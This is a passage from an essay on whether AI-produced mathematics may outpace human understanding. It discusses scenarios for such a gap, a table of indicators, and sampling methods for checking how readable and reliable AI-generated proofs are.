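In the mildest outcome, people fall behind for a while, then catch up as explanations improve. For that to happen, most results must contain ideas short enough to teach, AI systems must get better at explaining as they get better at proving, and someone must pay people to check the explanations. Events in autumn 2026 were somewhat encouraging. Lei and Ren produced a full, readable account of the Navier–Stokes proof in about two months, and most of the original Riemann code turned out to be unnecessary.

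A second possibility is a gap confined to some fields or parts of fields. It would arise where results have no short explanation, like the 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples, or where nobody wants the explanation enough to pay for it. Bessis's two layers of mathematics would be a gap of this kind. Such a gap could last a long time as long as the readable part didn't depend on concepts that exist only in the unreadable part. Mathematicians could safely cite a lemma whose proof they hadn't read, but they couldn't fully understand their own papers if the definitions came from a library that none of them understood.

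The gap would keep widening if AI systems built new results on earlier ones that people hadn't yet absorbed. Suppose each new layer of concepts takes an AI system one month to develop and a person two months to learn. After a year the person has learned six layers and is six behind, and after two years he is twelve behind. A good abstraction could help him catch up by replacing several layers with one idea. He would also catch up if explanations cut the learning time to three weeks a layer. The gap could therefore widen even if people were able to learn every idea and AI systems kept reasoning in human language, although it would be worse if either condition failed. It would also widen faster if universities trained fewer people to learn the new concepts, as Litt fears.

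A confined gap looks the most likely of the three. Some results already have no short explanation, and probably no one will pay to have every correct but minor theorem explained. Fame and money will probably attract good expositors to the important ones, as they did for Navier–Stokes. The danger of a widening gap seems greatest in AI research, where companies work in secret and race one another. This judgement rests on a few months of unusual events, and a single model that explained research well could overturn it.

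If OpenAI meets its target, AI systems could be producing most AI research by 2028, and perhaps most mathematics at around the same time. Laboratory science will probably take longer. Under the five-year test, nobody could tell until late 2031 whether the results of autumn 2026 had left a lasting gap, or until 2033 at the earliest for a field that AI took over in 2028. It would be wise to start measuring before then.

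### What to measure

| Indicator | Evidence by early December 2026 | Sign of a widening gap |
|---|---|---|
| Time from release to a readable account | About two months for Navier–Stokes; no such account yet of Yang–Mills or the Riemann hypothesis | Longer waits for results of similar importance |
| Share of results that a person can defend | Nobody seems to have measured it | A falling share as output grows |
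| Withdrawals and errors, with and without formal proofs | 3 of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts withdrawn, none with Lean code | More errors for each paper that someone reads carefully |
| Share of preprints crediting AI with a substantial contribution | 6 per cent in August | A rising share without a matching rise in expositions |
| Later work that uses the idea and not only the theorem | A few papers on the Navier–Stokes construction | Theorems that everyone cites and whose methods nobody uses |

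An average waiting time based only on results that already have a readable account would be too short, because it would leave out those still waiting for one, such as the Riemann proof. The sample should include results that are still waiting, and also obscure ones, since famous results get help early. The Algorithmic Bridge describes an AI-produced solution from the spring of 2026 that came out with companion remarks by well-known mathematicians, and the field still took about two months to digest it.

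A learned society could estimate what share of the results in a large release people can defend by drawing 40 at random and inviting anyone to present each result to two specialists and answer their questions. If people succeeded with 10 of the 40, the estimate for the whole release would be 25 per cent, give or take about 13 percentage points. Repeating this every year would show whether the share was falling.

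Withdrawals so far provide very little evidence about whether manuscripts with Lean code are more reliable. The three withdrawn manuscripts all lacked it, but so did about 55 per cent of OpenAI's October manuscripts, so three picked at random would all lack it about one time in six. The three also shared one error, which makes them closer to one piece of evidence than three.

It would be better to have specialists read 50 papers with formal proofs and 50 without. If 5 per cent of the papers of either kind contain serious errors, a sample of 50 will very probably include at least one such paper. In the papers with formal proofs, the specialists should concentrate on the written argument, which Lean hasn't checked.
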